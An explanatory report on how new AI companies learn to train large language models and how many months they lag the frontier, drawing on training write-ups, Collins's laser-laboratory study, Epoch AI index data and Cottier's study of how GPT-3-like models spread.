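# How new AI developers learned to train large models, and how fast

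## What a new developer has to learn, and how it could learn it

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, write code and reason through problems. OpenAI and Google led the early work. Since then, companies such as Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have built large, competitive models within one to a few years of being founded, while other companies with money and talented staff have fallen short.

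Computers, capital and training know-how each explain some of the difference. Training know-how is the knowledge, written down or not, needed to turn computing power and data into a strong model. An entrant is a company that begins training large models after others already lead, or an old company that starts again with a new team. Its progress is easiest to judge against the frontier, the strongest models publicly available at a given date. Its lag is the number of months since the frontier first reached the level of the entrant's current model.

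### How developers make a large model

The longest stage is usually pretraining. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and training adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Developers train it on good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages run on specialised chips called GPUs, and developers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in arithmetic operations. A more efficient training method achieves more with the same compute, so researchers also use the term effective compute for compute multiplied by the method's efficiency.

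The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, gives an unusually full account of one such project. Many developers release open weights (trained parameters that anyone may download), but the institute also releases its data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including two short extra stages on richer mathematics and code and on long documents. Post-training took about nine days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $2.75 million.

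The 56 days exclude the work of developing the recipe, which Ettinger and colleagues had done on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying it to the larger one. Post-training still involved a fair amount of search. The team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) side by side for 36 hours, because there is too little theory of that stage to predict which will work. They also lost at least a day of the final reinforcement learning to unstable hardware.

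### Where the know-how comes in

Reading published research is not quite enough to choose a good data mixture. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained a small model of 3 billion parameters called SmolLM3 and described the work at length, including its mistakes, in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team began with code as 25 percent of the training text because a published study recommended that share, but scores on English tests fell markedly, and the team settled on 10 percent. Scientific papers can also make small models worse, although they look like ideal training text. The team had also tried published algorithms that choose the mixture automatically, but these mostly gave more weight to whatever text was plentiful, and testing mixtures by hand produced better results.

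Few developers design an architecture, the internal structure of the network, from scratch. Most start from a proven design, which others have already spent years debugging. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, in this case 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. After choosing a starting point, a team changes one thing at a time and keeps the change only if a test shows that it helps.

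Those tests have to be small to be affordable, but small tests can mislead. Developers therefore use a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that shows whether a change still helps as the model grows. Interpreting results from the smallest models is a skill of its own. Ettinger and colleagues ran experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters, which do no better than chance on many standard tests. To find out which measures are informative at that size, they analysed 25 small models from an earlier project and 70 open-weight models. For mathematics and code, they settled on measuring how much probability a small model gives to the right answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer itself.

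The developer then has to keep the run going on thousands of chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super* (2026), Intel engineers Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues spread one model over 12,288 GPU units of the Aurora supercomputer and kept about 90 percent of the ideal speed. They wrote their own training library to do this, with features to keep a run going through faults. But they trained that model on only 100 billion tokens, against 5.5 trillion in the pretraining of the Allen Institute's model, so their work shows much less about sustaining a long run than about speed at scale. Mixture-of-experts models also have faults of their own. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes sudden jumps in the loss, runaway values confined to a few experts, and "dead experts" that stop contributing while the usual statistics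 still look healthy. Using diagnostics built for these faults, the team saw a single isolated spike in the whole run.

When to stop or restart a run may be the hardest thing to learn from a paper. Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Training speed collapsed within hours of the launch. The shared storage was dropping parts of the data set, and after the engineers fixed that, the slowdowns continued because of a flaw in the program that feeds data to the GPUs. They replaced that program, fixed a noisy loss, and relaunched. The run then went smoothly for two days, but at about 1 trillion tokens SmolLM3 was scoring below its predecessor at the same point in training, although the predecessor had only about half as many parameters.

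The loss curve looked fine throughout, but the team noticed the problem by comparing the model with intermediate copies it had kept of the older one. Because it had tested nearly everything else, the team suspected the code that splits the model across two GPUs, which had given both parts the same random seed. The engineers found the bug within a day and restarted training, reasoning that they would otherwise pay almost twice as much for a model no better than the last one. Many other problems, including jumps in the loss, can be corrected while the run continues.

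Much of the rescue relied on things from earlier projects: a data-feeding program that had worked before, saved copies of the previous model, and the memory of an old shuffling bug. A newcomer might borrow the program and the saved copies, but it would need the people who remember the bug.

### The routes, and what each one predicts

A new developer can acquire know-how through three channels. It can hire people who have already trained large models, study what others publish (papers, technical reports, code and open weights), or learn by its own trial and error. It can also copy rivals' models, chiefly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Copying can give the developer a capable model without teaching it how to make one from scratch, though the result may look much like learning from the outside.

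*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, an earlier work by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sorts the spread of AI models and methods into open publication, replication, incremental research and multiple discovery. Those categories describe how a product such as a trained model comes to exist in a second place, whereas the channels in this section describe where a developer learned how to make it. A team that replicates a model, for example, may have learned how from papers, from a new colleague or from its own failures.

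If new developers learn mainly by hiring experienced people, teams with such staff should progress faster than teams without them, even when both read the same papers and have similar numbers of chips. An established company should also speed up soon after it hires an experienced team. If new developers learn mainly from papers, teams without experienced staff should keep up wherever others publish their methods and fall behind in whatever the leaders keep secret.

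If developers learn mostly by trial and error, first models should disappoint, even when veterans build them, and developers should improve faster the more training runs they do. Hugging Face leans toward this view in a guide that calls model training a "learning-by-doing discipline". It expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year, and cites Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, and teams may release often because they are already good. Hugging Face also estimates that two or three people are enough to pretrain a model like Llama 3. If that is right, a few good hires would make a large difference.

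An entrant that relies on copying should show a different pattern, improving soon after a rival's release but finding it hard to pass that rival.

The channels overlap more than the predictions imply. A veteran brings lessons from a former employer's training runs, so hiring is partly a way to acquire the results of someone else's trial and error. Papers are also more useful to readers with enough experience to guess which recommendations will hold up in a new setting, as the episode with the 25 percent of code suggests. The most informative cases are entrants that had one channel and clearly lacked another.

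How new developers learn affects how long a leader stays ahead. Rethink Priorities lists the leader's margin and the number of serious contenders among the main things that the spread of know-how affects. If developers learn mostly from papers, leaders can lengthen their lead by publishing less. If they learn mostly from experienced people they hire, the lead lasts until some of the leader's staff leave. If every entrant must learn from its own training runs, the lead lasts at least as long as those runs take. How developers learn also bears on whether an AI system that has read every paper but never worked in a laboratory would know enough to train a strong model. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that published science leaves out tacit knowledge and most knowledge of what failed, and that more reading of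 the same kind cannot restore either. Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that practitioners do not or cannot put into words. As evidence, the paper cites a program that learned from chemists' unpublished failed experiments and then chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. The paper covers the natural sciences and sets aside fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a result in seconds. Model training falls somewhere between, since a small test takes hours and a full run takes weeks or months. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the argument, since its experiments indicate that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and put it into words for novices. A system with access to a laboratory's internal records might therefore recover much of what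 the papers omit.

### Collins's laser laboratories

The sociologist Harry Collins worked out how to study this kind of question in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Gas lasers need an even electrical discharge through the gas, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by firing pulses too short for an arc to form across the axis of the beam. It had a working device in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970.

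In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, research grant applications, and citations of the original papers, and found none he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories the technique had come from. Success was easy to judge by whether the laser worked.

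Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Four of the twelve links through which the know-how travelled involved someone moving for a longer period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built the laser itself. Collins heard of two cases in which people tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

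Contact did not guarantee success either. Visitors often went home, failed, and had to come back or telephone, partly because the people they visited did not know which details mattered. At one point everyone thought the inductance of a transformer was insignificant, and a scientist at Origin realized only through previous experience that another laboratory's success depended on it. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory provided equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory could not manage this. Two others built working lasers without such precision, one with electrodes filed roughly from templates and the other, in America, with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

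Some of the silence was deliberate. Scientists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it. The most generous British laboratory was also the furthest ahead, so it had the least to fear from the others.

Collins qualifies this. Someone could always reinvent the laser unaided, and a British and a French laboratory did reach a later design within six months of Origin. He chose a new, experimental field, which he calls untypical, partly because tacit knowledge shows up well there. Later articles also gave much more detail, including manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to build a laser from such an article, but it telephoned the article's authors first and changed its electrode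 material after the call. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a similar case. Russian scientists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, and Western scientists managed to repeat the measurements only in 1999, some 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

The same method can be used to study AI companies by listing who tried, establishing who succeeded, and asking what contact each had with earlier builders. One clear success without any contact would be strong evidence that contact isn't necessary. The finding may not apply as well to AI, because software can be copied exactly, unlike an electrode, and AI developers have published far more than Origin had by 1971. On the other hand, failures can be harder to notice in AI. A laser that fails gives no beam, while a model with a bad random seed still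 improves, only less than it should.

### Why the company record is not an experiment

Money explains little about who succeeded in building the lasers Collins studied, because a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory already owned. Among AI companies, money and compute differ enormously and vary together with know-how, so the effect of know-how is harder to isolate.

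Compute is the most serious problem, because it can substitute for knowledge. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 what it would take to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. With about $2 million of compute, a team would need skill and hardware found only in the top three to seven laboratories. With about $10 million, it could afford waste and failed attempts, and four people with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion parameters would be enough. Both figures are rough, but they mean that a developer's model may not show whether the developer relied on skill or money.

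Trial and error also depends on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that, among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. A new developer with few chips can therefore learn less by trial and error, however talented its staff.

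The effect of hiring is hard to separate from the effect of money. Investors give large sums to founders with a record at a leading laboratory, so the companies with veterans are often the ones with chips. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes top researchers moving repeatedly between the leading companies, and notes that they choose employers partly for their technical resources. This movement also makes it harder to find entrants with nobody from an established laboratory to use as a comparison.

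A company that started in 2025 had better open models, code and data to build on than one that started in 2021, and stronger models from rivals to copy from. A shorter lag may therefore reflect a better starting point rather than faster learning. The record also favours survivors, because a company that gives up or sells itself before releasing a model seldom explains what went wrong. The companies that do publish choose what to tell.

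Comparing two entrants with similar compute but different staff is more informative than comparing a rich company with a poor one. So is comparing a single company before and after it changed its team. The equivalent of a laser built from written sources alone would be an entrant with no veterans and modest compute that came close to the frontier without using a rival's outputs.

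## How many months it took to catch up

"Catching up" can mean the time from a company's founding to its first competitive model, or the company's lag behind the frontier. The two measures can give different results. Thinking Machines released its first model at most 19 months after its founding, which is fast, but it was about nine months behind the frontier, a longer lag than most rivals had at the time.

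### From founding to a competitive model

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes release dates for most well-known models, along with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. In the table, a model counts as near the frontier if it came out less than six months after the first public model to reach its score. Founding dates are less exact, because a company may date its founding from its incorporation, first funding or public launch. The last column therefore counts from 1 January of the founding year, which gives the longest time each company can have taken.

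| Company | Founding year | First model with an Epoch score | First model near the frontier | Longest it can have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | 31 months |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 | Mistral Large 2, 24 July 2024 | 19 months |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok-2, 12 December 2024 | Grok-2, 12 December 2024 | 24 months |
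| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, 2 November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 24 months |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi K2, 12 July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 37 months |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Inkling, 15 July 2026 | none by August 2026 | – |
| Reflection | 2024 | none by August 2026 | none by August 2026 | – |

Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot started earlier than the table suggests. All three had earlier models in public use in 2023, but Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Thinking Machines had no model before Inkling, according to HFS Research's *LLM rivals bunch up on performance*. The cut-off also makes Anthropic seem to have caught up sooner than it did. Claude 2 came four months after OpenAI's GPT-4 but scored almost seven points below it, and Anthropic did not draw level until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, up to 38 months after its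 founding.

Mistral and DeepSeek each released a first model within their founding year and came near the frontier 10 and 14 months later, respectively. This fits the idea that developers learn from their own early runs, but funding could also explain it, because a first model helps a company raise money for chips. The dates also don't show a clear difference between companies with and without staff from established laboratories. xAI, whose founders came largely from such laboratories, and DeepSeek, whose staff mostly did not, both took at most two years to catch up.

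Catching up was also easier in some years than in others. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. So for companies that started in 2023, the best score to match hardly changed at first. By early 2025, the top models were also closer in performance. On a leaderboard where users vote on answers, the best model's margin over the tenth-best fell from about 12 percent to 5 percent in a year, according to Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025).

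### Turning index scores into months

Rather like an IQ test, the index combines a model's benchmark scores into a single measure of capability, *c*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, and a model's expected score on it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch estimates all the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, choosing the values that best predict the observed scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

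How many months a point represents depends on how fast the frontier rises. Epoch AI first estimated a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024, or 1.25 a month. Its later fit, on data from 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year, or just under 1.2 a month. That trend line starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

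Kimi K3, for example, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. Epoch's line was at 163.4 that day, so K3 was 6.1 points behind. At 1.2 points a month, that is a lag of 5.1 months. The older rate gives a little under five months.

Another way to measure the lag is to skip the fitted line and look up the first public model that scored at least as high as K3. That was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 4.4 months earlier. The strongest model below K3 was GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) arrives at the same range, but prefers fitted lines because the lower figure understates the lag and the higher one overstates it.

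The two methods can disagree by more than this. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6, had a lag of 5.0 months by look-up and 7.6 by the line, because the best public models of autumn 2025 scored several points below the line until Google's much higher-scoring Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. Tiny differences in score can also change the lag by look-up. Thinking Machines' best model, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.3. If it had scored a fifth of a point less, its lag by look-up would have been two months longer.

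The scores are not precise enough to support that conclusion. Epoch's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, equivalent to about two months in either direction. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores change. GPT-4 scored 126 in the September data and 122 in the November version charted by Globaia, a group that makes data visualisations. Computing lags from a single version is safer than combining scores from several.

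The number of months that a one-point gap represents has also changed. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a five-point gap meant ten months. At 14 points a year, the same gap means about four months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from inside the company between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR found Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index, up from about 15 before. At that rate, a five-point gap is about two months. A new developer can therefore reduce its lag in months while falling further behind in points.

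### The smallest and largest lag of each company

The figures below are in months and cover 1 January 2025 to 13 August 2026. They come from Epoch AI's September data and use the look-up method, so they tend to be low. A company with the top score has a lag of zero.

| Company | Smallest lag | Largest lag | Lag on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 (June 2026) | 7.3 (November 2025) | 0 |
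| DeepSeek | 1.1 (January 2025) | 12.3 (April 2026) | 6.2 |
| xAI | 2.8 (July 2025) | 10.1 (February 2026) | 6.2 |
| Moonshot | 4.4 (July 2026) | 10.6 (November 2025) | 5.3 |
| Meta | 4.6 (April 2026) | 18.8 (April 2026) | 6.2 |
| Mistral | 7.8 (May 2025) | 19.8 (August 2026) | 19.8 |
| Thinking Machines | 9.2 (July 2026) | 10.2 (August 2026) | 10.2 |

A company's lag grows by a month for every month it goes without releasing a better model, so the largest lags mostly occur just before a new release. Meta's largest and smallest lags both fell in the same week of April 2026, when the first model from its rebuilt team replaced Llama 4. Part of Mistral's lag may be due to Epoch not having scored some of its models.

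Some companies that nearly caught up later fell further behind. DeepSeek's R1 appeared about a month after the full version of o1, but 15 months later DeepSeek was a year behind, and it had made up only half of that gap by August 2026. xAI also slipped after its best showing. Mistral had been only 3.5 months behind in July 2024, before the period in the table. Staying close to the frontier therefore probably requires companies to continually acquire new know-how, more compute, or both.

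DeepSeek released R1 one month after the full o1. That is too little time to train and test a model of that size, so DeepSeek can hardly have learned much from the full o1. It must have been working on reasoning already, perhaps prompted by the preview that OpenAI had released four months before R1.

Anthropic's 7.3 months illustrate a limitation of a general index, which can show a company as well behind even when customers prefer its product for the work they care about most. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic did not compete for the top of the usual leaderboards in 2025, when it was making Claude the default tool for programmers.

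The best evidence for the last months of 2026 comes from another index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the same look-up method to it, counting from the day a model's weights became public. Moonshot's lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. The 64-day lag is the shortest among the recent releases on Raschka's list, and it continues the improvement that Epoch's scores show for Moonshot since late 2025. The frontier also rose above its trend in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's index, according to Globaia, compared with about 168 on Epoch's trend line.

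### Do open models catch up twice as fast in each era?

Cloutier and colleagues make a stronger claim about speed. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. For each era they chose benchmarks typical of the time and ran most of the tests themselves. They scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, gave each benchmark equal weight in the average, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

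In the early era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In the reasoning era, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

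Three eras give only two ratios, which are weak evidence of a trend. Counting from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, the early gap lasted almost 17 months. The next gap, 8.5 months, was half as long, but the drop after that was between 29 and 44 percent. The larger figure depends on starting the agentic era with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose that model because experts regard it as the start of the era, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests.

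The pattern also disappears on Epoch's index. In the reasoning era, R1 passed the o1 preview after 4.3 months. In the agentic era, open models took between four and five months to pass Opus 4.5 and just over seven to pass GPT-5.2, which Kimi K3 did after GLM-5.2 fell just short. Catching up took at least as long in the agentic era as in the reasoning era. Epoch's index mixes old and new benchmarks, whereas Cloutier and colleagues picked tests to suit each era. Either choice is defensible, but the halving depends on which one is used, so it is weak evidence for a law.

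Even a solid result would not show how newcomers learn, because the split between open and closed models does not match the split between new and established developers. Meta, which closed the early gap, had been doing AI research for years. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is one of the leaders that open models have to catch. xAI does not figure in the comparison, since none of its models is among those that closed a gap. The eras measure how quickly a new kind of capability spreads once a leader has shown that it works. Cloutier and colleagues think rivals identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and replicate it, with some help from distillation.

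### Open and closed models at the end of 2026

Open-weight models still provide the most frequent measurements of the gap, and many of the best of these models come from new developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag on the general index at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it estimated a slightly larger lag of four months, or 8 points, for the period since January.

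Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got 4.4 months by a different method, using METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch's running list of its findings, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly gave a gap of about seven months.

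Raschka found a shorter gap as of 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Those 93 days include the 29 since Kimi's release, when the gap was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, a level a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier.

Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend in the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until it reached zero, and so forecast that the gap would close on that date. He also checked 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag stayed flat at about five months. That turned out to be the more accurate prediction.

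Estimates of the same model's lag can differ between indexes by far more than the trend they are meant to show. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applied the look-up method to 23 successive record-setting open models, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It gives DeepSeek-V3 the widest lag, 9.8 months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the narrowest, 2.2 months. On Epoch's scores, V3 was 3.4 months behind and V4 Pro was 8.5, so DeepSeek appears to be speeding up on one index and slowing down on the other. The Intelligence Index relies on current, difficult tests, and older models bunch together near the bottom, where their ranking is noisy.

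### Why a lag can look shorter than it is

Developers train towards public benchmarks, and newer developers may do so more. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the measured gap too small. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers cannot optimise for directly. This is the most direct evidence, and it suggests the true lag could be around twice the usual figure.

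Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, when earlier estimates had put China 6 to 12 months behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they preferred Fable for their own daily work. *On Kimi K3* estimates that K3 is at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and that it is closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining. If so, a single figure for the lag doesn't show which part of the know-how Moonshot had caught up on.

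Leaders also delay releasing finished models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class. An entrant that releases its model within weeks of finishing is therefore compared with leaders' models that finished training months earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* tries to correct for this by estimating when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Its trend lines suggest they will do so about 11 months after Mythos Preview, or a little under nine on Moonshot's own trend. These forecasts rely on a few data points and an estimated score for Mythos, but both intervals are far longer than the 4.4 months that the look-up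 method gives for K3.

Copying also shortens the lag. Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the attempts helped. Even without copying, catching up is probably easier than leading, because the leader's release shows which direction works.

Finally, an average lag makes catching up look easier than it was, because it covers only the companies still releasing models. Epoch AI's data include scored models from sixteen organisations for 2023. Nine of those organisations have none for 2026, including Baichuan, 01.AI, Stability AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made the Falcon models. Some, such as the chip maker Cerebras, may never have tried to lead, and others may have released models that Epoch did not score.

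## How others matched GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities was the first to examine systematically how the ability to train large models spread. It covers the two years after May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He wrote detailed case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and surveyed the other similar models he could find more briefly.

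Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Seven of the nine cases qualified. The exceptions were PanGu-alpha, which Huawei built with Chinese research institutions, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI.

Cottier then asked how each model had come about. In open publication, a developer makes its own model available. In replication, a second developer trains a model with the same architecture from scratch, and it scores within 2 percent of the original. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a model that is at least as good. Until May 2022, incremental research was the usual way to obtain a GPT-3-like model. Cottier counted nine such models, many larger than GPT-3 or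 trained by a more efficient method. He thinks their developers could probably have replicated GPT-3 but had more to gain from beating it.

### Seven months to a better model, 23 to an open one

The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, from Google's laboratory DeepMind. It finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 and 14 months after GPT-3 finished training, if Cottier's best guess of October 2019 is right. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders waited about 18 months to learn that anyone had done better than GPT-3.

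DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, had joined from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Because DeepMind had a former OpenAI researcher, its own experience and plenty of chips, we can't tell how far the GPT-3 paper alone would have taken it.

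The rest of Google took about 18 months to pass GPT-3, with its PaLM model. Cottier concluded that both laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the conviction that larger language models would be so useful. He estimated that GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. The most useful thing these two developers learned from OpenAI was probably that scaling worked.

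Other companies followed, starting in 2021. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced its model 12 months after GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had raised about $34.5 million, finished Jurassic-1-Jumbo at about the same time, and the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu published their models by the end of 2021. AI21 Labs was the closest to a new entrant, since the others were large, established companies.

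Matching GPT-3's size was easier than matching its quality. PanGu-alpha had about 200 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier gave roughly equal weight to three possible reasons: the developers ran out of time, ran out of money, or hit a technical fault they could not fix.

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was the first GPT-3-like model whose weights outside researchers could obtain, though they had to apply. It was also the first explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier judged successful. Its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was about 2 percent below GPT-3's, just within his limit for a successful replication. Readers then pointed out that people who used the model found it much worse than the benchmarks suggested, and Cottier replied that he would probably not call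 it a successful replication if he were starting again.

That makes 23 months a minimum. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu announced in August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but people also had to apply to get its weights.

### What it cost Meta to follow OpenAI

The table gives Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

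| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier had no record of what either company spent on experiments, so he assumed that a project's total compute costs about three times as much as its final run, based on his own judgement and a conversation with one researcher. The eightfold drop from $49 million to $6 million therefore comes mainly from a sevenfold difference in the cost of the final runs, and doesn't show how much trial and error OpenAI had spared Meta.

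Better chips explain much of that sevenfold drop. Meta's A100 GPUs had a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, against 125 trillion for the V100s that OpenAI used, and the two chips rented for similar prices in 2022. Meta also reported reaching 47 percent of peak speed, against 21 percent for GPT-3. Together, these differences gave Meta five to six times as much calculation per GPU-hour. Meta could buy the faster chip, but its higher utilisation was probably partly due to skill. The A100's larger memory also helped, and Cottier was unsure whether developers measure utilisation in the same way.

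The staffing figures are better evidence that the task had become easier. If everyone had worked full time throughout, GPT-3 would have taken about 2,300 person-days and OPT-175B about 860. But Cottier counted the core teams from the contributions listed in each paper, and his intervals are plus or minus 50%. Meta's smaller team also produced a weaker model than GPT-3.

Sources differ on how long Meta's training run lasted. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *OPT-175B* dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 calendar days, but a member of the team gave 56. At the speed Meta reported, about 1,000 GPUs could have done the arithmetic in 33 or 34 days. Much of the run was therefore not spent on useful calculation, and Meta's engineers published a logbook of the problems they were dealing with.

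### Compute first, then expertise

Cottier named access to compute as the main obstacle. Successful developers needed $1 million to $10 million for compute, which he estimated cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project. The raw training text for GPT-3 cost well under $1 million. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model on its own by the middle of 2022.

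Cottier ranked expertise second among the obstacles. Apart from the large open collaboration that built BLOOM, only laboratories with teams of ten or more had succeeded. The people he interviewed stressed the engineering needed to spread training over many machines, which universities find hard to hire for. He acknowledged that salaries understate this obstacle, because a company may be unable to find the right people at any ordinary salary. He expected about 100 more developers to build such models by August 2024 if compute were the only barrier, but cut the number to 20 after allowing for talent.

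Cottier's view that money can partly replace skill rests on a formula:

total cost = *Q* × *P* × *K* × *D* / *U*

*Q* is the number of operations in the final run, and *P* is the list price of an operation on a chip running at peak speed. *K* is the project's total compute divided by the final run's compute, so failed attempts and experiments raise it. *D* is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and *U* is the fraction of peak speed that the developer's chips reach.

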